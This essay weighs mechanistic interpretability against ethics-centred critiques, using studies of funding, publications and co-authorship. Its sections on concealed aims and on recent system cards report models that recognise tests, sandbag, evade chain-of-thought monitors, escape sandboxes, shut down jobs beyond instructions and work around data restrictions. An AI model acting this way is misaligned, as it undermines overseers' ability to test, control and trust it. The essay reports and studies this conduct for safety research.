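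Vallor and Luger's case is stronger where no measurement could settle the question. The summit aimed to stop bad actors from causing "significant harm" and to keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions". Knowing how a network works doesn't qualify someone to decide which harms are significant or whose values to follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly recommends that policymakers expand the range of experts and tools they use to manage AI risk. Only technical experts can write and read a circuit diagram, and Data & Society (2024) argues that accountability is harder to achieve when this is true of assessments.

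At least two papers, from 2025 and 2026, make related arguments explicitly about mechanistic interpretability. The milder, *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025), asks who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. It divides the audience into developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. In its table of methods, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders suit only developers, while counterfactual explanations (which show what change to the input would have altered the result) suit the other three groups.

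Dhar and colleagues call these matches starting points and still give mechanistic methods a place, saying that auditors may need evidence about internals too. They worry about what they call epistemic inequality, where developers and validators get rich access to a model's internals while a patient or defendant gets a vague rationale. To show how easily this happens, they invent a tool that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Designing its explanations for the clinician seems natural, since the clinician decides on treatment, but it can leave the patient out.

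Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, all at Sony AI, presented *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The paper draws on Karen Barad, a theorist who developed a philosophy of knowledge from the physicist Niels Bohr's work on measurement. Barad holds that an observer, an instrument and the thing observed have no fixed boundaries until the observation establishes them.

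Applied to AI, this means that an explanation doesn't lie inside a model waiting for someone to find it. Morreale and colleagues express the contrast in symbols. In the view they reject, a tool A produces a representation of the model M, and a human H reads the explanation E from it:

E = ψ_H(φ_A(M))

If the tool adds no distortion, φ_A leaves M more or less unchanged and the explanation was there all along. In their own view, each partial explanation depends on the model, the tool, the person and the context C together,

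δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

and a fuller explanation comes from comparing several of these. The symbols are shorthand for a philosophical position, and nobody could calculate anything with D.

Morreale and colleagues draw their best evidence from circuit research itself. Anthropic's researchers group features that seem related, but Morreale and colleagues point out that some features in a group labelled "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. They also cite a finding that a single method can produce several incompatible explanations of the same network. Researchers' choices clearly influence what ends up in a circuit diagram.

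The diagram may still describe something in the model. Morreale and colleagues write that the model "vanishes" and leaves only what the simplification produced, but they pay little attention to experiments on the original network. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the California features in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". They chose the features' label, but changing the label alone couldn't have produced that answer.

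If explanations depend partly on who makes them, it matters who does and who can't. Morreale and colleagues say that a few institutions dominate mechanistic interpretability and set its political agenda, and that these institutions pursue interpretability "at all costs" even though their own researchers admit that progress has been modest. They add that seeing inside a system won't help the people it affects if they have no power to make claims or seek remedies. That last point is convincing for the job applicant and for Beth. For the dominance of a few institutions, they point to funding and affiliations but don't count either. (The evidence on funders and employers is a separate matter.)

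Defenders can point out that Sharkey and colleagues include a section on socio-technical problems in their agenda for the field and acknowledge that the research takes place within a broader society. One of the section's two parts is about turning technical progress into levers for AI policy and governance, an ambition that Morreale and colleagues quote as a sign of the field's political reach. Both readings are fair, because leading researchers recognise that their work has a social context and also want technical findings to carry more weight in policy.

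### Does technical work push out social work?

If safety has social parts, technical work can't do the whole job. It doesn't follow that technical work displaces work on the social parts. That is a claim about cause and effect, and it needs evidence that money, attention or policy would otherwise have gone to those parts.

Suppose a funder spends $10 million a year, $6 million on technical research and $4 million on social research. If its budget doubles and all the new money goes to technical research, the social share falls from 40% to 20%, but social research still receives $4 million. If the budget stays the same and the funder moves $2 million from social to technical research, the share also falls to 20%, but now technical research has displaced social research. Shares alone can't distinguish the two cases. Grant records could, especially with evidence of what the funder would otherwise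 have supported. A donor who cares mainly about human extinction, for example, might have chosen another technical project or a different cause.

Evidence about attention might come from researchers who changed fields, or from editors and conference organisers who dropped one subject to make room for another. Publication trends in safety and ethics are also relevant, but they have the same problem as the funder's shares. Displacement is perhaps most plausible in policy, because ministers and legislative committees have limited time. Successive drafts of a law could provide evidence of it if drafters removed duties to consult affected communities as they added technical tests, and the negotiators' records linked the two changes.

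Deepak P makes a similar argument about the EU's AI Act. He observes that the April 2021 draft used "safety" mostly to mean the safety of people, alongside health and fundamental rights. In December 2023, a European Parliament press release described a deal to ensure that AI in Europe "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". He takes this as a sign that concern had moved from people to the technology. But he is comparing a legal text with a press release, and the press release mentions fundamental rights in the same sentence. Comparing the binding articles in each draft would be a much better test.

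Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, makes a similar allegation about American policy, saying that a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris in November 2023 firmly anchored policymaking to "safe AI". Harris's definition covered threats to individuals, communities and the most vulnerable as well as to humanity as a whole. This could mean that safety was coming to include social harms, although the speech doesn't show which kind of expert would deal with them.

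The UK taskforce is better evidence of priorities because the government said whom it was hiring. But Vallor and Luger also list several publicly funded British programmes that brought engineers together with lawyers, ethicists and social scientists in the same period. Showing displacement would require evidence that those programmes lost money or influence as the taskforce grew. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* reports a broader claim by Ahmed and colleagues, that a safety culture focused on the technical problem of alignment drives much of today's research and policymaking. If they are right, that culture is influential, but this would not show that other approaches have lost influence.

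The two kinds of work can also help each other. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued that formal results about systems that exploit a flawed proxy for their goal are a reason both to take AI safety seriously and to widen participation in AI's development. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a model. The model did modestly better on bias tests than one trained on principles the researchers had written. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the camps but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want. Stanford's account of the workshop still names community advocacy groups as a notable omission from much work on AI safety.

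None of these works measures whether mechanistic interpretability in particular displaces other approaches to safety, and the answer could vary by institution. A linguist who traces a circuit displaces nothing if her funder would never have supported a study of hospital patients. Displacement would be clear if a regulator cancelled its meetings with patients because a company had submitted a circuit analysis.

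## The safety researchers' case for studying model internals

Safety researchers argue that some faults in an AI system may leave so little trace in its behaviour that patients, auditors and ordinary tests would all miss them, and that studying the model's internals might find them before they do damage. They rarely argue that a regulator should stop meeting patients because a company has sent it a circuit analysis, which would be a mistake.

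### The argument from concealed aims

One of the fuller statements of this claim is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on mechanistic interpretability that Anthropic's chief executive published in April 2025. Other researchers have supplied parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable AI system may be able to tell when people are testing it, and may behave well for that reason.
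2. If so, good behaviour in tests can't separate a system with good aims from one that conceals bad aims.
3. The system's internals might separate them.
4. A powerful system with concealed bad aims could harm everyone, including the communities that the critics speak for.

If all this is true, researchers have a strong reason to study internals, and the critics have their own reason to support them. An "aim" here means only a tendency to steer towards some outcome across many situations, and it needn't involve consciousness.

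Amodei says that looking for deceit by talking to a model is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might tell you something, but you wouldn't rely on it. Barez and colleagues argue that the usual behavioural safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers wish while keeping a different aim. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. They mean the whole field of interpretability, not only its mechanistic branch.

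How badly testing fails depends on how reliably a model recognises tests, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a model with a concealed aim recognises a share r of all tests and behaves well in those. In each of the others, it misbehaves with probability m. Its chance of passing n independent tests is

(1 − (1 − r)m)ⁿ

Let m be 0.5 and n be 100. A model that recognises 90% of tests has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognises 99%, the chance is 61%, and if it recognises every test, it always passes. To pass a large set of tests, then, the model has to recognise nearly all of them, or the tests have to miss the kind of opportunity in which it would misbehave. Real tests aren't independent, though, since one clumsy detail, such as an implausible company name, could reveal hundreds of them at once. A model that always suspected it was being tested would also behave well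 in real use.

### Amodei's reasons and his deadline

Amodei traces a series of problems to the fact that developers don't design what a model learns. Developers struggle to rule out misaligned behaviour because they can't predict it. They can't block every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions) because they have to discover each one by trial and error. Lenders can't use such models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. Biologists learn little from a protein prediction whose basis they can't follow. Opacity also makes it harder to judge whether a model is sentient, a question Amodei expects to matter in future.

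Amodei acknowledged that there was little evidence for the danger that worried him most, that models would develop a general tendency to deceive people for the sake of power. Experiments had shown models lying when researchers guided their training in somewhat artificial ways, but he knew of no solid evidence from realistic settings. He said he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. Good behaviour does not settle the question, because a model with concealed aims would be expected to behave well, just as a model with good aims would. Amodei argued that interpretability would make the question testable, because researchers might catch a model "red-handed". For this to be a fair test, a thorough search that found nothing would have to count against the theory of concealed aims.

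Amodei's long-term goal is what he calls a "brain scan" for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks and other faults. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after treatment. Amodei wants them to treat interpretability findings like test examples, which developers keep out of training so that the results remain a reliable check. If a company trained a model to keep a "deception" feature inactive, the model might learn to deceive without activating it, and the scan would falsely reassure developers.

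To show that the tools had some practical use, he described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability productively. This is a sensible way to test the tools because the organisers knew the right answer. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, which nobody knows about a new commercial model.

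Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious, betting on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates the tool might arrive years after the systems for which it was most needed. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% at most.

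The urgency also depends on Amodei's belief that nobody can stop AI's progress, only steer it. He was "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down to address risk, even within democratic countries. But in late 2026 his own company, Anthropic, delayed a new model. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* that Amodei had announced on 30 November that the company needed more time to strengthen its protections before the release. He also called for the US government to have the power to halt the development of models that their developers can't control. One delayed release is not an industry-wide slowdown, but it weakens the assumption that the only choice is how quickly to advance interpretability. Anyone who thinks a longer pause is possible has less reason to accept research on internals as the main safeguard.

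### Written reasoning became less dependable

Current models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can look for concealed aims in this text, which is much easier to read than activations are to interpret. But the text is still an output, and a model can leave things out of it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that this kind of monitoring had become less dependable. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

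Those results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so they show that it can hide, not that it is inclined to. The company found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol had. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. That partly supports Amodei's case, but mechanistic interpretability is only one candidate, and the need for better tools doesn't show that its tools work.

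Astra's design raised a related concern because it uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning in activations instead of text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring. Companies' design choices therefore create part of the problem that interpretability tries to solve, and a rule about model design might also help solve it.

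### What Anthropic looked for inside its models

Evidence about models' awareness of tests has also grown. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic assessed a model it released in November. The company placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to separate a program from other systems, and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

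This looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Better aims and better recognition of tests could each have lowered the escape rate. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and scored almost as well, at 3.3%, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

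To decide between readings like these, Anthropic uses interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testers. More is public about how it used internals before releasing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 7 April, reports the company's assessments of it at length. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then estimated which features most influenced its behaviour. The features they found included ones they labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

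The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes episodes from the same card in which earlier versions of the model overstepped their instructions. One escaped a restricted environment and then publicised the exploit on public websites. Another, asked to stop a single evaluation job, shut down others as well. The institute reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. The models, however, were using reckless or deceptive means to pursue goals that users had given them. Such evidence shows that a model can hide what it is doing, but not that it has an aim of its own, which the argument depends on.

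The researchers also examined the model's internals for signs that it suspected a test without saying so, which its text alone would not have revealed. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the card, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The model's written comments about being in a test had risen by about 30% from Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic attributed that mostly to more refusals and to changes in how the model phrased them.

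Researchers can then intervene, as in the Dallas experiment, to test whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the representations of being tested in Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. The same intervention produced a larger rise in deception in the later Claude Opus 4.7. These results are probably the best direct support for the idea that models behave well partly because they recognise tests. However, suppressing one representation can disturb others, so some of the decline in behaviour may have had nothing to do with suspicion.

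Anthropic doesn't treat such evidence as conclusive. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists among the assessment's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newest card, notes that Anthropic considers this reason weaker for Mythos 5.2 because the model is more capable. The company still rates the risk as low because it thinks its other reasons are enough, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

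In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases that the company judged to have had minimal impact. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Amodei could no longer say, as he did in 2025, that no unexpected behaviour had reached a major level of concern. But people can study this kind of overreach from logs and transcripts, and it isn't yet the conclusive evidence of misalignment that he hoped interpretability would provide.

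### Curiosity and what it pays for

Some researchers would defend studying model internals even if the worry about concealed aims proved mistaken. Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, took this view in a December 2025 dispute among interpretability researchers over mechanistic interpretability.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda and others, warns that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. It proposes that researchers choose a meaningful goal on the way to safe advanced AI, and then a "proxy task" that gives reliable feedback, such as finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. The post says that research driven by curiosity can be very effective, but that researchers should check its results against a proxy task.

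When asked about *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* at a workshop, Bau answered with the story of Venetian glassmaking, as described in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). The story supports basic research because craftsmen learned to make clear glass long before anyone ground it into telescope lenses, so nobody could have justified the early work by its later use in astronomy. Another researcher, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, cites Newton and Darwin to argue that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. They fear that constant attention to impact steers people away from such work.

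Interpretability research has had some small practical successes. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Geva and others, which described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns to stored information. The paper didn't propose a practical use, but its account later helped researchers locate facts inside models and edit them without retraining. In another case, researchers studying a chess program extracted concepts that were new to human players and could be taught to them.

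Successes like these are easy to collect afterwards, and they don't show how many curiosity-driven projects led nowhere. Orgad and colleagues report that most citations of interpretability papers are for their ideas, not for changes to how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. They accept, citing Bau, that foundational work may eventually prove useful, but they want researchers to explain how their findings matter outside the field. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is more sympathetic to the defenders. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he writes that success stories are multiplying while outsiders' responses range from scepticism to dismissal.

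Bau's defence of curiosity is also in tension with Amodei's argument. If dangerous systems are a year or two away, a discovery that proves useful in 2045 comes too late, and the deadline is a reason to prefer Nanda's proxy tasks. Curiosity doesn't favour circuits over other subjects, either. An ethnographer who spends three years in a hospital also can't say in advance what she will learn, and she may find something that changes how hospitals choose patients. Bau's argument is a good reason to protect open-ended research, including ethnography.

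### One set of tools for fairness and safety

A further defence is that the choice between safety and fairness is partly false because the same methods serve both. Orgad and colleagues list bias beside hallucination and vulnerability to adversarial inputs as failures that can persist, or get worse, as models grow. Ordinary evaluations can detect such failures, they argue, but can't explain where they come from. Someone who can find the components responsible for an unwanted behaviour could correct them without retraining the model, whether the behaviour is a hidden backdoor or a stand-in for gender. Their examples include concept erasure, a family of techniques for removing particular learned associations. (Experiments on bias test how well such corrections work.)

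This is plausible because the mathematics of a sparse autoencoder is the same for a feature for deceit as for a feature for pregnancy. But what researchers find with it depends on what they look for. Summaries of the Mythos Preview card highlight features related to manipulation, concealment, security and guilt, which are natural things to examine in a model that can attack computer systems. To discover whether the same model treats two job applicants differently, someone would have to test it on applicants, and have the time and access to investigate. Having the tool doesn't guarantee any of this. Orgad and colleagues seem to recognise the difficulty, since they ask researchers to specify who can act on a finding and how. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, which she can't learn from a list of interacting layers.

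### A shared danger and unequal costs

Concealed aims are also only one way AI could do serious harm. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers may be doing what its user asked. The hospital algorithm that passed over sicker Black patients had no concealed aim. Amodei includes misuse in his essay and thinks that studying internals could help prevent it, but the argument from concealment gives no reason to look inside a model to address unequal access to care.

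Whether a system recognises tests, how much tests can then establish, and whether studying internals helps are empirical questions, and evidence on each has accumulated since 2025. But the argument also depends on what counts as a "bad" aim, which is a value judgement. Researchers who define alignment by the developer's intentions would find nothing wrong with the delivery company's pay network, though the drivers might disagree.

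The claim that a failure could harm everyone is also empirical, but it is unusually hard to test because nobody has observed a failure on that scale. Governments and companies often express it as a common interest. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists priorities for technical AI safety in general, and came out of a conference attended by more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. Song, Xue and colleagues argue that no country or organisation gains from AI incidents because the harm "would damage everyone collectively". The critics can accept this, since people who face discrimination could also die in a catastrophe and have as much reason as anyone to prevent one.

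A shared interest in survival doesn't determine how to divide a research budget. Suppose a funder has $10 million. Spending it on access to medical care would save 100 lives. Spending it on studying model internals would reduce the chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average. If the true reduction is one in a billion, the average falls to 8. No experiment can yet show which estimate is closer, so the funder can't tell which project would save more lives. Barez and colleagues, who support the research, count its opportunity costs among its risks.

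Better estimates would not remove the disagreement, even if they confirmed every empirical step in the argument from concealed aims. The calculation also depends on a moral judgment that a tiny chance of saving billions is interchangeable with the near-certain rescue of a hundred patients. Some people accept this judgment. Others think that patients whom an institution is wronging now have a claim to redress that doesn't shrink when someone else faces a larger but less likely danger.

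The word "everyone" can also hide differences in who is harmed. If an AI system disabled a city's hospitals, wealthy patients could travel elsewhere, but many others could not. Precautions also burden some people more than others. Amodei recommends controls on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two could give interpretability time to mature, and he writes that his proposals have "few meaningful downsides". Losing access to the chips would harm Chinese companies and researchers but not people in the United States, and Chinese patients might wait longer for medical tools built on them. Amodei could reply that the controls would make people in China safer too, but he is deciding for them whether that makes the controls fair.

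## Whose harms the research addresses: deception by AI systems or discrimination against communities

Safety researchers defend the study of model internals by arguing that models might conceal their aims, while their critics point to people who already suffer discrimination. Most published papers on interpretability mention neither harm, and a typical subject is how a language model recalls a fact. Both sides nevertheless write as though the research were devoted to one of these harms at the expense of the other.

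The best evidence on whose harms the research addresses comes from *Whose Safety?*, the study by Silva and Oduro that found that safety research relies heavily on automated metrics. It is a preprint from November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. It covers AI safety in general but counts interpretability separately.

### What the abstracts mention

Silva and Oduro start from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as though he stood for all of humanity, and casts Black and other marginalised people as the Other. They suspected that AI safety researchers do something similar when they decide which harms count as catastrophes. They predicted that research on racial harm would remain absent from the venues where safety researchers publish, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models instead of evidence from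 people, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem. They also stated which results would contradict these predictions.

Of the 69,290 papers, 76.5% came from machine learning conferences, 21.1% from language processing conferences, and 2.5% from three ethics conferences, including FAccT. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four groups: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. A second version of the model reread the 8,374 papers in the ethics and safety groups and discarded those that treated ethics or safety as a side issue. It then coded the remaining 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers in detail.

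Interpretability was the largest topic in safety, with 761 papers (35%). The category includes any work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models. It is therefore broader than mechanistic interpretability and probably includes papers by people with no particular interest in catastrophe.

About 2% of the interpretability abstracts, or roughly 15 papers, mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of all safety papers and 77.8% of ethics papers. The share was also low compared with other safety topics, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses), where it was 22%.

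The two fields also use different evidence. A paper can appear in several rows of this table, which gives Silva and Oduro's figures.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
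| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers were about nine times as likely as safety researchers to use data from participants, six times as likely to study a deployed system and twelve times as likely to carry out an audit. All 77 papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities were in the ethics group, and they used these kinds of evidence even more often than the group as a whole: 21% drew on participants, 19% on deployed systems and 14% on audits.

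Nine in ten of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted had no data from participants. Much of what they count as ethics is mathematical work on privacy or fairness, and privacy makes up almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the big machine learning conferences. Only 94 of the ethics papers were mainly about participatory or community-centred design, and 70 were about contestability and recourse, meaning a person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The research that critics of mechanistic interpretability want more of is also scarce in their own field.

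Nor does every study need participants. The Dallas experiment was about what happens inside Claude, and interviews would have added nothing to it. A claim that some tool helps human overseers catch a misbehaving model is different, because only a study of overseers could confirm it. (Research with people also costs more, which may explain some of the difference.)

### How much the definitions explain

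Part of the contrast follows from how Silva and Oduro defined the fields. Their rules classify explanations aimed at affected people, and most work on social bias in language models, as ethics. An interpretability researcher's paper on explaining loan decisions to applicants would raise the figure for ethics but not the one for interpretability. Silva and Oduro say they chose this definition because it matches the one frontier laboratories use in their safety frameworks.

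Their published totals allow an estimate of how much the rule matters. If all 31 papers they counted on explanations for affected people moved to interpretability, and all of them mentioned harm, the share of interpretability papers mentioning harm would rise from 2% to about 6%. Also moving the roughly 93 ethics papers that analyse model internals would still leave the share below 16%, even if the two groups did not overlap and every paper in them mentioned harm. The rule exaggerates the gap with ethics, but most of the gap would remain without it.

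The definition of harm is a more serious problem. Silva and Oduro told the model not to count catastrophic risk on its own as a harm to people. An abstract that proposed a way to stop a deceptive model from killing everyone would therefore score the same as one that mentioned no danger. So the 2% figure is good evidence that interpretability researchers seldom write about discrimination, surveillance and similar harms, but it can't show that they are indifferent to people.

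Abstracts are also a poor guide to researchers' moral concerns, since researchers use them to advertise results. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) propose better ways of explaining a model's mechanisms. They mention no harms in the abstract, but in an impact statement at the end of the paper they raise problems with training data and carbon emissions, and say that other work is more urgent than their own.

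The labels seem reliable enough to support a difference this large. When Silva and Oduro had a model from another company recode a sample, the two models' labels for whether an abstract mentioned harm to people matched in 85% of cases. One author then read the 32 abstracts where the labels differed and agreed with the original label for 25 of them. Nobody checked how often both models made the same mistake.

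### Deception is rare in the papers too

Silva and Oduro found 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception, 11 about evaluating dangerous capabilities, two about controlling models that might work against their developers, and one about biological risk. Together these make up 1.3% of the safety papers in their study, although such dangers feature heavily in public arguments for safety research.

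There is more research on deception than these 14 papers. Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one main topic, so a study that used a model's internals to detect lying might appear under interpretability. They also covered only conference proceedings, leaving out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, which matter a great deal for this topic. For example, Anthropic described its experiments on Mythos Preview's awareness of tests in a system card, and the community that formed around Chris Olah's programme published mostly on forums until 2023.

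Still, the number undermines the defence that the researchers behind the 761 interpretability papers have no time to study discrimination because they are busy preventing catastrophe, although some of them are. Vilas and colleagues warn that, without clear overall questions, researchers may choose what to study based on the available technology. Factual recall is convenient to study because an experimenter can check whether Paris is the capital of France. Deception is harder because few models have a hidden aim that researchers already know about. The fairness of a decision about a job applicant is also hard to check, for different reasons. If researchers choose subjects for convenience, giving deception a lower priority wouldn't by itself lead them to study discrimination.

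### Did safety research push ethics aside?

Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers the ten conferences accepted. In 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Silva and Oduro describe safety as "overshadowing AI ethics", which a reader could easily take to mean that ethics shrank.

Ethics research did not shrink, at least at these conferences. It stayed between about 5% and 7% of accepted papers, and because the conferences nearly tripled in size, the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. The balance between the fields changed a great deal without either one shrinking, as with the funder in the earlier example whose budget doubled and who spent all the new money on technical research.

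The evidence for displacement is a little better at the seven machine learning and language processing conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. But ethics fell from a recent peak, and its share in 2025 was still larger than before safety research took off. Ethics made up about 3% of papers at these conferences in 2020–22 and 4.7% in 2023–25, estimates derived from the share of ethics papers that Silva and Oduro report at the ethics conferences in each half of the period. One year's decline could be the start of displacement or an ordinary fluctuation.

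Interpretability is even less likely to be the cause. Interpretability papers, counted together with a small number on monitoring, fell from 56% of safety research in 2020 to 33% in 2025, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining language models. The number of these papers rose from about 19 to about 417, but the 2025 total was only 2% of the papers the conferences accepted that year.

Safety research may still have displaced ethics research in other ways. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students, and conference papers are weak evidence about grants or ministers' attention. Research on race has grown without spreading widely. Papers with a substantial focus on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 but stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research. The three small ethics conferences published 55% of these papers, while the four machine learning conferences,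 where most safety research appears, published 30 in six years.

### Separate circles of co-authors

If safety and ethics researchers worked together often, it would matter less which field published a given paper. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes with whom. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords from each field, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They then drew a network of everyone who had written at least two of these papers, with links between coauthors.

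Their main result is that 83.1% of links joined people from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. Network researchers call this tendency to link with similar people homophily. The overall figure is higher than both field figures because a cross-field link counts against each field but only once in the total. The three percentages fit a network in which, out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 join one of each. Same-field links then make up 47 of the 64 links involving a safety researcher and 36 of the 53 involving an ethics researcher.

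If people in such a network had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would still have joined two people from the same field. The observed share was 83%, and Roytburg and Miller's comparisons with randomised networks confirm that the separation is not due to chance.

But those 100 links don't account for authors who belong to both fields. By Roytburg and Miller's keyword scores, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, more than the "pure" safety and "pure" ethics authors combined. The percentages suggest that the calculation either left them out or assigned each to one side. Using words from both lists doesn't make someone an expert in both fields, and a single keyword could change an author's label. Even so, the division looks less stark when half the authors have some connection to each side.

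Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from co-authorship in general, where a few prolific people link everyone else, and only a small part comes from any division between safety and ethics.

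Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work. A FAccT researcher might follow research on sparse autoencoders without ever writing a paper with the people who do it. Roytburg and Miller suggest that each field use the other's methods. Ethics researchers could use mechanistic interpretability to audit algorithms more deeply, and safety researchers could use participatory design to find out which human values a system should follow.

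### Which harms should come first

Evidence about papers and co-authors can't show which harms deserve priority. In 2023, an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Silva and Oduro quote his answer that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

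The argument for putting catastrophe first is based on scale. Extinction would kill everyone, and nobody could repair it afterwards, whereas a society that allows a biased hospital algorithm can at least discover the mistake and compensate the surviving patients.

Tegmark's remark is true, but it doesn't establish which work should come first. A man with a heart condition won't need his flat if he dies, but he would still be unwise to ignore an eviction notice. The order depends on how much each kind of work would help, and on whether doing one really prevents the other.

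Silva and Oduro answer the argument from scale by disputing what counts as a catastrophe. Following Wynter, they say that anti-Blackness was used to justify slavery and colonialism and continues to make Black deaths acceptable. On this view, a catastrophe is already under way, and the hospital algorithm is a small part of it. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is.

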